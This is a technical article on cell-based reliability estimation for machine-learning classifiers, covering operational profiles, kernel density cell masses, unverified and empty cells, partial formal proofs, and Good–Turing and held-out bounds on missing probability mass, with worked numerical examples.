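# How cell-based reliability estimates treat inputs with no data, no verification or no place in the operational design domain

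## How a cell-based reliability estimate is built

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as camera images, into a fixed set of classes. Before a vehicle relies on a classifier to read traffic signs, an assessor has to estimate how often it will be wrong in use. Cell-based reliability estimation is one way to do this. The assessor divides the space of possible inputs into many small regions, called cells, and estimates the classifier's error rate in each. The overall estimate is the average of these rates, weighted by how often real inputs fall in each cell.

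Some real inputs will fall in cells for which the assessor has no evidence. Perhaps nobody has collected data there, the budget ran out before anyone tested the classifier on those cells, or the inputs lie outside the conditions the designers planned for. The assessor still needs a number for each of these cells to compute the average, and the final figure can depend more on how the assessor chooses those numbers than on anything the assessor measured.

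### Reliability depends on use

The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it will fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

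A reliability figure has to start from a description of use. Software engineers call this the operational profile, which Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". For a classifier, it is the probability distribution of the inputs the system will meet. If the profile changes, the reliability changes, even if the software stays the same. Zhao takes an example from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), where OpenAI's language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the model would get about 13% wrong. With the proportions reversed, it would get about 41% wrong.

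For ordinary software that acts on request, such as a system that shuts down a plant, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. The equivalent for a classifier is the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi. Draw one input at random from the operational profile: pmi is the chance that the classifier gets it wrong. Written as an integral over all inputs x,

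pmi = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at x, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right.

An assessor can estimate pmi by drawing labelled inputs at random from the profile and counting the mistakes, but this takes many inputs when mistakes are rare. To show with 95% confidence that pmi is below 0.0001, an assessor needs about 30,000 independent labelled inputs without an error. Isolated tests are also less informative for classifiers than for some other software. If a calculator is written to ignore spaces, one test of "17+25" covers every way of spacing it, but an image classifier may get one photograph right and a copy with a few slightly altered pixels wrong. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed testing many inputs in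 a small neighbourhood around each data point and weighting the results by the operational profile.

### From an integral to a sum

Suppose the cells do not overlap and together cover the whole input space. The integral then splits into one piece per cell, and each piece is the product of two quantities. One is the cell's operational mass, the probability that the next input in use falls in it. The other is the cell error rate, the probability that the classifier gets an input drawn from that cell wrong. Adding up the pieces gives

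pmi = Σ (operational mass of cell i × error rate of cell i)

This is an identity, so every difficulty comes from the numbers the assessor puts into it. With three cells of mass 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and error rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2, the sum is 0.0007 + 0.0025 + 0.0100 = 0.0132. The third cell receives only 5% of inputs but contributes about three quarters of the total.

The error rate has to be measured against the true label. Zhao and colleagues call this error rate "unastuteness" to distinguish it from robustness. Robustness only measures whether the output stays the same when the input changes slightly, so a classifier that labels every input "dog" is perfectly robust but useless.

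Both halves of the formula are older than deep learning. Software testers had long divided a program's inputs into classes and tried a few from each, a practice known as partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, analysed it with the same weighted sum, multiplying the chance that an input falls in each class by that class's failure rate and adding the results. In most of their simulations, random tests found failures nearly as well as partitioned ones, and they argued that a run of successful tests builds confidence only if the tests mimic operational use. They also described an ideal class, in which either every input succeeds or every input fails, so one test is enough to show which, and explained why testers cannot expect to find such classes in practice. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure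 when testing reveals no failures*, worked out formulas that combine random test results with the distribution of inputs. The cell model for classifiers keeps the weighting, but its requirement is weaker than Hamlet and Taylor's ideal, because a cell may contain both successes and failures provided that one label is correct throughout.

Cells can also be large. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system should operate, into situations such as a dry, calm day. They estimate a failure rate for each situation and weight it by how often the situation occurs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does much the same for groups of language models working together. Large cells are easier to fill with data, but a single failure rate then has to represent a great variety of inputs.

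### The four steps on a unit square

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the 2021 model and set it out in four steps in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Both papers explain the model with an example from a Siemens Mobility challenge. The inputs are points in a unit square, each with one of two labels, and the task is to bound the probability that a trained classifier mislabels the next random point. If the labels stand for red and green traffic lights, calling a red light green is the dangerous mistake, but the example also counts calling a green light red.

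The assessor measures the smallest distance between data points with different labels, then divides the input space into cells smaller than that. In the example, the estimated distance is 0.004013, so Zhao and colleagues chose square cells with a side of 0.004. That gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells, each with an area of 0.000016.

Each cell is meant to have one correct label, so that one labelled point gives the right answer for the whole cell and the assessor can test thousands of new points there without paying anyone to label them. Existing points in the same cell cannot have different labels, because they differ by at most 0.004 in either coordinate. Zhao and colleagues assume that future points will also share their cell's label. They support this with earlier research on image datasets, which found that the distances between images of different classes are several times larger than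 the perturbations common in robustness studies. But a new point could still fall closer to the other class than any earlier point did, and Zhao has since warned that a small distance between two inputs does not by itself establish that they have the same correct label.

**Estimating the mass of each cell.** With 62,500 cells, simply counting the data points in each would give a very ragged profile. The two papers use kernel density estimation instead. The assessor places a smooth bump over every observed point and averages the bumps, so that the curve is high where points crowd together and low where they are scarce. In one dimension, for n points X₁ to Xₙ, the estimated density at x is

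density(x) = (1 / nh) · Σ K((x − Xⱼ) / h)

K is the shape of the bump, here the normal bell curve, and the bandwidth h sets its width. A bandwidth that is too small leaves a spike over each data point, and one that is too large smooths away the profile's features. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.2 by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts points held back from the fit. They then multiplied the density at the centre of each cell by the cell's area to get the cell's mass.

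A bandwidth of 0.2 is fifty times the side of a cell, so the mass of any one cell comes mostly from data points many cells away. A cell with no data can therefore get as much mass as a neighbour that contains some. Because a bell curve never reaches zero, every cell gets a positive mass, including cells in the gap between the two classes, where the separation assumption implies that no real input should fall. Some of the probability also falls outside the square (nearly 30% at this bandwidth if the points are spread evenly over it), so the cell masses add up to less than one unless the assessor rescales them.

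All this assumes the data are a random sample from the operational profile. Often they are not, because developers prefer to train on roughly equal numbers of each class, whatever the proportions in use. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data or supplementing them with records from similar products and with simulations. This step does not require labels, which helps.

To estimate a cell's error rate, the assessor draws random points from inside the cell, runs the classifier on them, and records the fraction on which its answer differs from the cell's label. Five mistakes in 1,000 draws give an error rate of 0.005. The assessor samples uniformly across the cell, on the argument that inputs so close together differ only by noise. When mistakes are very rare, the assessor can use a more efficient sampling method, as Zhao and colleagues did for images.

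The simplest version understates uncertainty when none of the 1,000 draws produces a mistake. The estimated error rate is then zero, and the formula the papers use for its variance also gives zero. But a cell with a true error rate of 0.003 would produce no mistakes in 1,000 draws about one time in twenty.

**Adding up.** The assessor multiplies mass by error rate in every cell and sums the products. To carry the uncertainty along, Zhao and colleagues treat all the masses and error rates as independent. Writing m for a cell's mass and e for its error rate, E for an expected value and V for a variance, the variance of the total is then

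V(pmi) = Σ [ E(e)² · V(m) + E(m)² · V(e) + V(e) · V(m) ]

The variance of a mass is estimated by refitting the density to many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the mass varies. An upper bound with 97.5% confidence lies 1.96 standard deviations above the estimate.

In the running example, the estimate is 0.004891 and the published bound is 0.004899. (The results table lists 0.000004 as the variance, but the bound follows only if that is the standard deviation. A variance of that size would put the bound near 0.0088.) The gap is small largely because the calculation treats errors in the cell estimates as independent, which Zhao and colleagues concede is hard to justify in practice. Neighbouring cells get their masses from the same data points, so if one estimate is too high, the next probably is too. In the extreme case, where the errors in all 62,500 cells move together,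 the standard deviation could be as much as 250 times larger (the square root of the number of cells), which would raise the bound to about 0.007. No version of this calculation covers the chance that the assumptions about labels or sampling are wrong.

### What the method gives on synthetic data

Zhao and colleagues ran the four steps on the Siemens example and on two datasets they generated, one with sparse training points and one with dense. The middle column of figures is the unweighted average of the cell error rates.

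| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Unweighted average of cell error rates | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 250 × 250 | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Synthetic, sparse | 250 × 250 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Synthetic, dense | 500 × 500 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

The last two columns show the effect of the operational profile. In the running example, the classifier tends to fail near the boundary between the classes, which runs near the middle of the square, where the data are densest. Weighting by mass therefore raises the estimate by more than half. In the sparse dataset, the profile is nearly flat, so the weights barely change the estimate.

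The gap between test error and pmi is harder to interpret. If the test points were a random sample from the operational profile, test error would be a fair estimate of pmi, and the two should differ only by sampling noise. On the sparse dataset they differ by a factor of almost ten. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of the classifiers, which make few mistakes over the square as a whole. But the gap could also arise because the method uses a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions as the true label in cells without data, so a cell that the classifier consistently gets wrong looks almost free of errors. The gap is widest where data are sparse and narrowest where they are dense, which fits this explanation, though three datasets are too few to settle it.

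### The missing error rates

Even on the square, putting a data point in every cell would take at least 62,500 points. With cells of the same side length, a cube has 15.6 million cells and a ten-dimensional space has about 10²⁴. Images have thousands of dimensions, so Zhao and colleagues first compressed the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset to 8 dimensions and the small photographs of CIFAR10 to 16. Even then, they could test only the 170,000 MNIST cells and 23,000 CIFAR10 cells with the greatest mass.

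More data would fill some of the empty cells, but Dong and colleagues expect most to stay empty permanently, because only a small share of such tiny regions correspond to any physically plausible image. An assessor cannot tell in advance which cells are plausible, and the sum includes every cell. Kernel density estimation gives each cell a probability mass, even without data, but estimating its error rate requires a label and a test, which the assessor lacks for a large part of the input space.

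## Sorting operational probability by the evidence behind it

Cells can lack an error rate for different reasons that need different remedies, so it helps to sort the operational probability by the evidence behind it before choosing any numbers. Each part of the probability must go in exactly one class, because the sum counts anything in two classes twice and treats anything left out as error-free.

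Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues distinguish three types of cell: normal cells (whose data points share one label), empty cells and cross-boundary cells. A full sorting also needs a class for cells that have data and a clear label but go untested, and a class for inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD).

| Class | Inputs in the class | What the assessor lacks |
|---|---|---|
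| (a) Evaluated | Inputs in cells that have data, one label and a measured error rate | Only precision |
| (b) Empty | Inputs in cells with no data point | An independent label |
| (c) Cross-boundary | Inputs in cells whose data points have different true labels | One label that holds throughout the cell |
| (d) Skipped | Inputs in cells that have data and one label, but no test | A test |
| (e) Outside the ODD | Inputs outside the stated operating conditions | A reason to expect the other evidence to apply |

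In the unit-square example, class (c) starts with no mass because the cells are small enough that none holds two labels until new data arrive. Dong and colleagues attribute cross-boundary cells to noisy or insufficient data, and suggest redrawing the partition if the estimated gap between the label classes changes significantly. A label boundary can also run through a cell whose few data points share a label, but that cell still goes in (a) once the assessor has tested it, because the sorting can only reflect the available evidence.

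Class (d) depends on how the assessor spends the testing budget. Zhao and colleagues propose ranking cells by probability mass and testing from the top until the tested cells account for, say, 99% of the total. Dong and colleagues draw a random sample from neighbourhoods built around the collected data points. This leaves the empty cells in class (b) out of the calculation without accounting for them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building the list of neighbourhoods this way can introduce bias, but the variance they report reflects only the random choice of which neighbourhoods to test.

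### Inputs that fit two classes

An empty cell that the assessor also had no time to test fits both (b) and (d). To settle such cases, the assessor can ask the following questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Is the input outside the ODD? It goes in (e), whatever its cell contains.
2. Does its cell contain data points with different true labels? It goes in (c).
3. Is its cell empty? It goes in (b), even if someone has tested the cell using a guessed label.
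4. Has the cell gone untested? It goes in (d).

Everything else goes in (a). Question 3 comes before question 4 because more computing time would resolve class (d) but would not give an empty cell a label.

The third question matters for published results. MNIST has 70,000 images, and Zhao and colleagues tested 170,000 of its cells, so at least 100,000 of them contained no image. Their only label came from the classifier's own vote, so under this rule they belong in (b), although they look like evaluated cells in the results.

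The first question applies to inputs rather than whole cells, because a cell can straddle the edge of the ODD. When one does, the assessor splits its probability mass, assigning the part outside the ODD to (e) and sorting the rest as usual. The assessor also has to decide which ODD to use. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) keeps its categories of data separate only relative to a particular part of a system. In its example, a component for use during take-off covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The machine-learning model inside the component covers only sea level and up, because there were too few data from below. An input from 500 feet below sea level is therefore outside the model's ODD but inside the component's.

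A written ODD can also be incomplete. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that meet every stated condition but would have fallen outside the ODD if the designers had listed one more condition, such as air temperature. The first question doesn't identify these inputs, so they are sorted into one of the other four classes. Monitoring the system in use may not reveal them either, because nobody is recording the missing condition.

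### Two kinds of empty cell

Dong and colleagues expect most empty cells to stay empty, but some will fill as operational data come in. The permanently empty cells include those for real scenes that the application never meets, such as the inside of a fridge for a traffic-sign reader, and those for images of pure static. For simplicity, they treat all empty cells alike, but only cells that can eventually fill have any operational probability.

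This follows from the definition of mass. If the next input falls in a cell with probability p, the chance that the cell is still empty after n independent inputs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a cell has a probability mass p above zero, the chance that it is still empty after n inputs shrinks towards zero as n grows. A cell with a mass of one in a million has a 37% chance of being empty after a million inputs, and a 0.7% chance after five million. A cell that stays empty forever therefore has a mass of zero, so its error rate doesn't affect the sum.

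The number of empty cells is a poor guide to their total operational probability. Dividing the pixel space of MNIST into cubes with a side of 0.3 would produce more than 10⁴⁰⁰ cells, and the dataset's 70,000 images can occupy at most 70,000 of them. Almost all cells would be empty, whether the empty cells together receive 1% of future inputs or 90%.

No system runs forever, though, so an assessor cannot ignore a cell just because it has stayed empty for years. If ten billion cells each have an operational probability of 10⁻¹², any one of them has a 99.9% chance of still being empty after a billion inputs, but together they receive about 1% of all inputs.

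The two kinds of empty cell also look identical in the data, and kernel density estimation gives both a positive mass. Some of the mass estimated for class (b) may therefore belong to images that never occur, and any error rate the assessor assigns to that mass penalises the classifier for those images.

Testing these cells also wastes effort. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, found that three existing tools for generating test images produced many invalid ones, which added testing effort without a clear benefit. Common measures of test coverage did not distinguish valid images from invalid ones, so a tester could improve the score by adding more invalid images. Reporting the share of cells tested has the same problem, because testing cells that contain only static raises that share without reducing the unverified mass.

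### Partly proved cells

Besides sampling a cell, an assessor can run a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every input in a region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which a tool can prove a property, find a counterexample, or fail to reach an answer within the time limit. If the tool proves that the classifier gives the true label for every input in the cell, the cell's error rate is zero. A counterexample shows only that the classifier can go wrong somewhere in the cell. If the tool reaches no answer and there are no sampling results, the cell stays in (d).

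Failing to verify a cell is weak evidence against the classifier. Dong and colleagues ran the verifier AI2 on one region for each of four image classifiers, and it could not verify any of the four regions. The error rate estimated by sampling was below 10⁻¹⁸ in three of the regions and 0.42 in the fourth.

Often a proof covers only part of a cell. Let s be the share of the cell's volume in which the verifier has proved the classifier correct, and assume that inputs are spread evenly over the cell. The classifier makes no mistakes in the proved part, and at worst it gets everything else wrong. So

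cell error rate = s × 0 + (1 − s) × (error rate in the unproved part) ≤ 1 − s

The conservative choice is therefore 1 − s. Both papers instead give the proved proportion itself as the error rate, which is evidently a slip. Under that rule, a cell with a proof for 90% of its volume would get an error rate of 0.9 when the bound is 0.1, and a fully proved cell would count as always wrong.

To keep the classes separate, the assessor can split a partly proved cell, putting the proved share in (a) with an error rate of zero and the rest in (d). Counting the part in (d) as failure gives the same total as using 1 − s for the whole cell, but the split shows how much of the total is assumed. The assessor could also sample the unproved part. If that part is 10% of the cell and has an error rate of 0.02, the whole cell has an error rate of 0.002 and belongs in (a).

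The bound changes if inputs are not spread evenly. If the proof covers 90% of the volume but only 60% of the inputs that arrive in use, the bound is 0.4. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, a tool that can work with uneven distributions. PREMAP2 estimates the proved share by sampling, so it also gives a confidence interval for that share. A cautious assessor would use the lower end of the interval as s.

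For images, the larger difficulty is that s can be tiny. A verifier's proof often covers a cube around a single image. If that cube is 99% as wide as its cell, it fills 98% of the cell in two dimensions but only about 0.04% in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. The bound on the error rate is then 0.9996, hardly better than with no proof.

Splitting the region into pieces and proving as much as possible of each can help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *PREMAP* for a small MNIST network. When each pixel could change by up to 0.06, their method covered the whole region in about three seconds. At 0.09, it needed 563 pieces and about six minutes to reach its target of covering 75% of the inputs that the network classified correctly. To get s, the assessor must multiply that 75% by the share of the region that the network classifies correctly. Dong and colleagues tested MNIST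 regions that allowed changes of up to 0.3, so proofs on this scale would still leave much of such a cell unproved.

### Inputs that a latent space cannot represent

Both reliability papers compress their images with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder reduces an image to a few numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an image. The assessor estimates the operational profile in the space of these numbers, called the latent space. Robustness concerns small changes to pixels, so the assessor still has to test in pixel space. To do this, the assessor decodes points from the latent space into images and tests a small neighbourhood around each image.

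The encoder maps every image to a point in the latent space, including images that the decoder cannot reproduce. Suppose the decoder reconstructs a graffiti-covered stop sign as a clean one. The graffitied image adds to the probability mass of the clean sign's latent cell, but the assessor only tests images close to the clean one. That mass appears to belong in (a), although the evidence comes from different images. *TEASMA* (2023) points out a similar limit in an autoencoder-based measure of test coverage, which can only count inputs that resemble the autoencoder's training data.

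Such an input belongs to no cell that the assessor has tested, so the assessor should sort it by its surroundings in pixel space. It goes in (d) if it is inside the ODD and the cell around it holds labelled data, and in (b) if that cell has no data.

The assessor can look for these inputs by checking how well the autoencoder reproduces a fresh sample of operational images. Autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar images less precisely, and *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) describes several methods that use this to detect invalid test images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verified a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, but only for runway images that a generator network could produce. For each of 10,000 training images, they searched for the closest image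 the generator could make. One version of the generator matched the real images closely. Another produced only views from between the dashes of the centre line, so a guarantee based on that version would have left out much of the runway.

Katz and colleagues define "recall" as the share of real images within a chosen distance of a generated image. If an assessor measures recall on a random sample of operational images, using the size of the tested neighbourhoods as the distance, one minus recall estimates the operational probability that the tests did not cover.

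That mass could be very large. For an underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed colour images of 256 × 256 pixels to eight numbers, and the reconstructions kept the objects but blurred the background. The tested neighbourhoods allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.06. The reported reconstruction loss on test images was about 0.003. If that is a mean squared difference per pixel value, a typical value was off by about 0.055. An image falls outside the neighbourhood if even one of its 196,608 values is off by more than 0.06, so under that assumption hardly any real image would lie in the neighbourhood of its own reconstruction. The assessor would need a separate argument that the blurred details do not affect the classifier.

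### A worked allocation

Suppose an assessor has sorted all the operational mass of a classifier and arrived at these invented figures:

| Class | Operational mass | Inputs per 100,000 | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluated | 0.970 | 97,000 | 0.004 |
| (b) Empty | 0.020 | 2,000 | None |
| (c) Cross-boundary | 0.002 | 200 | None |
| (d) Skipped | 0.007 | 700 | None |
| (e) Outside the ODD | 0.001 | 100 | None |

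The error rate in (a) is an average over its cells, weighted by their mass. Those cells contribute 0.970 × 0.004 = 0.00388 to pmi, or 388 mistakes per 100,000 inputs. The other four classes make up the unverified mass, which is 0.030. Writing e for the unknown error rate of each class,

pmi = 0.00388 + 0.020 e(b) + 0.002 e(c) + 0.007 e(d) + 0.001 e(e)

If the unknown rates averaged 13% across the unverified mass, that 3% of inputs would produce about as many mistakes as the other 97%.

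## Estimating how much probability lies in cells never observed

Missing mass is the probability that the next input falls in a cell not seen in the sample so far. The assessor multiplies it by the error rate later assigned to these empty cells. The share of past inputs that fell in empty cells is always zero, so it cannot serve as an estimate. An assessor can instead integrate a fitted density over the empty cells, infer the missing mass from the number of cells seen exactly once, or collect a second sample and measure what share of it falls in cells the first sample missed.

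### Adding up a fitted density

In kernel density estimation, kernels centred on data points in occupied cells extend into empty cells and give them probability, so the total probability of the empty cells depends on the bandwidth.

The spill is easy to calculate for a bell-shaped bump. If a data point lies a distance x from an edge, the share of its bump beyond that edge is Φ(−x/h), where h is the bandwidth and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the point is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width w, and h is well below w. The average share that spills over both edges is then

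2 · (h/w) · ∫ Φ(−u) du ≈ 0.8 · h/w

because the integral from zero upwards is about 0.4. A square cell loses mass in two directions. The table shows how much of a bump stays in its own cell on average (the last two rows use the exact formula, because the approximation fails for wide bumps).

| Bandwidth, in cell widths | Share of the bump that stays in its own cell |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 85% |
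| 1 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.006% |

The last row is the running example on the unit square, with a bandwidth of 0.2 and cells 0.004 wide. At that bandwidth the estimated density cannot exceed 1/(2πh²), or about 4, so no cell can have an estimated mass above 0.000064. A thousand occupied cells would therefore receive at most 6.4% of the estimated probability, even if nearly every real input fell in one of them. Cross-validation stops the assessor from choosing the bandwidth at will, but it selects for a good fit to the density as a whole. A bandwidth that suits the crowded middle of the square may still give a poor estimate of which cells will ever receive an input.

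The same calculation applies to the square itself. With w = 1 and h = 0.2, evenly spread data would put 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of the mass outside the square in each dimension. In two dimensions, that leaves 0.84², or 71%, inside and 29% outside. In a ten-dimensional cube, 82% would be outside.

Zhao and colleagues describe no rescaling to correct for this. Dong and colleagues describe none for the square either, but in their version for images they divide by the sum of the sampled weights, so the weights add up to one. Without rescaling, the leaked mass counts as error-free. If 29% had leaked in the running example, rescaling would raise the estimated pmi from 0.0049 to 0.0069. The real correction is probably smaller, because the data in that example are concentrated towards the middle.

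Rescaling corrects the total probability but not the shape of the estimated density. For evenly spread data, the estimate is nearly right at the centre of the square but only a quarter of the true value at a corner. A central cell therefore gets about four times the probability of a corner cell, even though the two are equally likely in use.

### Cells seen exactly once

The standard estimate of missing mass does not use densities. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple argument for the formula, but Good later forgot it.

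One simple argument works by leaving out one input at a time. Take a sample of n inputs and set one aside. If its cell contains none of the other n − 1 inputs, it landed in a cell that those inputs had left empty. This happens exactly when the input is alone in its cell. Repeating the exercise for every input and averaging the results gives the Good–Turing estimate,

missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

where N₁ is the number of cells that contain exactly one input, known as singletons. With 10,000 inputs and 200 singletons, the estimate is 0.02, the figure for empty cells in the worked allocation above. The assessor needs no labels and no bandwidth, and does not have to know how many cells exist.

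Each trial uses n − 1 inputs, so the estimate is right on average for a slightly smaller sample. If cell i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of N₁/n is

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is the probability that an input falls in the cell, times the probability that n − 1 earlier inputs all fell outside it. The sum for the missing mass after n inputs has one more factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term. The two sums differ by at most 1/n, or 0.0001 in the example.

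Chance matters more than this bias. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that for large samples the mean squared error is approximately

(1/n) · [ 2N₂/n + (N₁/n)(1 − N₁/n) ]

with N₁ and N₂, the number of cells that contain exactly two inputs, at their expected values. If 100 cells in the example contain two inputs, the typical error is about 0.002, a tenth of the estimate. In the worst case for any distribution, the mean squared error is about 0.61/n, which makes the typical error 0.008. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method can bring the worst case below about 0.25/n, or a typical error of 0.005, so there is limited room for improvement.

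Knowing the number of cells can tighten the bound on the Good-Turing estimator's error. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, found that the error is largest when all cells are equally rare, or when one is common and many others are equally rare. When inputs greatly outnumber cells, there are too few rare cells to cause much error. With ten inputs per cell, Skorski's formula lowers the constant in the worst-case mean-squared error from 0.61 to about 0.08.

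The number of cells seen twice also helps an assessor decide whether to collect more data. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) estimates that each extra input reduces the missing mass by 2N₂/n². In the example, the reduction is 0.000002 per input, so another 1,000 inputs should lower the missing mass from 0.020 to about 0.018. The paper also compared the Good–Turing estimate with the true missing mass on two synthetic distributions, one uniform and one in which probabilities fall geometrically, and found a close match over 100 trials.

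Several recent methods try to improve on the Good–Turing formula. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, use a genetic algorithm to search for the best estimator for a given sample, using the numbers of cells seen once, twice and so on. The mean squared error was roughly 80% of Good–Turing's, which would reduce a typical error of 0.002 to about 0.0018. *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (2026) covers the case where the relative probabilities of the observed items are known, as they might be if a simulator generated the inputs. The assessor can then remove some of the noise by replacing the observed number of cells seen once with its expected value. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) proposes a maximum-likelihood method for a different task, estimating the probability of every item at once. All of these methods still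 need a representative sample, and getting one is usually the larger problem.

### Bounds that hold for any profile

A safety argument usually needs an upper bound with a stated confidence. Theory offers bounds that hold whatever the operational profile looks like, provided the inputs are independent draws from it. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) uses one by McAllester and Schapire. With confidence 1 − β,

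missing mass < N₁/n + (2√2 + √3) · √( ln(3/β) / n )

At 95% confidence and n = 10,000, the second term is 0.092, so the bound in the example is 0.112, more than five times the estimate. To lower the bound to 0.001, the assessor would need about 85 million inputs with no singletons.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) gives a slightly tighter bound. With confidence 1 − δ, the error is at most 1/n + √(3/(nδ)). The bound is 0.098 in the example, and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 60 million inputs. Bounds like these must hold for even the least favourable profile, and they shrink only with the square root of the sample size. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) derives sharper bounds from the number of cells with few inputs.

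The bounds also assume a sample size fixed in advance. *The Voice of Optimization* describes a procedure that keeps sampling until the bound falls below a target, though its software draws 5,000 points at a time and stops when the Good–Turing estimate itself falls below 0.005. An assessor who checks a 95% bound after every batch has many chances to get one that is too low by luck, so the real confidence when sampling stops can be lower than 95%.

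Very small missing masses are harder to estimate. Suppose a sample of 10,000 inputs contains no singletons and one cell remains unseen. The chance of missing that cell is 90% if its probability is one in 100,000, and 99% if its probability is one in a million. The sample would look the same in both cases, so any formula would return the same estimate, although the true values differ by a factor of ten.

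Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that more data does not always solve this problem. They start with a distribution in which each cell is half as likely as the one before. They then split every cell after the first into two parts, one with a quarter of the cell's probability and the other with three quarters, in either order. Suppose a sample includes every cell up to and including the first part of some pair, but none after it. The same sample can occur whether the unseen second part is the larger or the smaller one, but the missing mass is 7/5 times as large in the first case as in the second. Any estimator must therefore be substantially wrong in at least one of the two cases.

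Such samples occur with probability at least 0.0002 at arbitrarily large sample sizes, so no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution. This lower bound on the failure probability is small, but Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the largest one. Good–Turing achieves a small relative error in large samples when the profile has a heavy tail, with many rare cells whose probabilities decline slowly. An assessor who doesn't know the shape of the tail can still control the absolute error. The assessor can reasonably report an estimate of 0.020 give or take 0.002, but not one of 0.00001 from 10,000 inputs.

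### A held-out count

The assessor can measure the missing mass directly with a second sample. After listing the cells occupied by the first sample, the assessor draws new inputs from the operational profile and counts how many fall outside the list. Because the list is fixed before the new inputs are drawn, each input has the same unknown probability of falling outside it, so the count follows a binomial distribution.

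If 200 of 10,000 new inputs fall outside the list, the estimate is 0.02 and the 95% upper bound is about 0.0225. If none of 3,000 do, the assessor looks for the largest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

Statisticians know this as the rule of three, because the bound is close to 3/n.

| Method | Bound when 10,000 inputs give an estimate of 0.02 | Inputs needed for a bound of 0.001, at best |
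|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing, McAllester and Schapire's bound | 0.112 | 85 million |
| Good–Turing, Maurer's bound | 0.098 | 60 million |
| Held-out count | 0.0225 | 3,000, plus the first sample |

The held-out count needs much less data because it treats the whole unseen region as a single event. The first sample can come from any source, such as a balanced training set, a simulator or a collection of rare cases, because it only determines the list of observed cells. Only the second sample has to represent real use, and it needs no labels. If the assessor sorts the second sample's inputs by the questions in the previous section, they can also use it to estimate the probability mass of the skipped and cross-boundary cells and of inputs outside the ODD.

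After counting, the assessor can add the second sample's cells to the list. The bound remains valid because adding cells cannot increase the missing mass, but it does not reflect any reduction. Maurer's variant goes through the last m inputs of a single sample in order and counts each one that enters a new cell, so later visits to that cell do not count. When none of the last m inputs enters a new cell, the 95% bound is about 8.6/m, weaker than the simple count's 3/m.

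The bound applies to the total probability of the empty cells, not to each cell separately. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) bounds the probability of the most probable unseen outcome. With 10,000 inputs, an assessor can be 95% confident that no single empty cell has a probability above about 0.001. But 20 empty cells with that probability would together account for 2% of the total, and a million very improbable ones could account for most of it.

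### When almost every data point is alone

In a high-dimensional space with fine cells, every data point may have a cell to itself. All n inputs are then singletons, and the Good–Turing estimate is 1. A held-out count will probably give the same estimate, because hardly any new input will land in an occupied cell.

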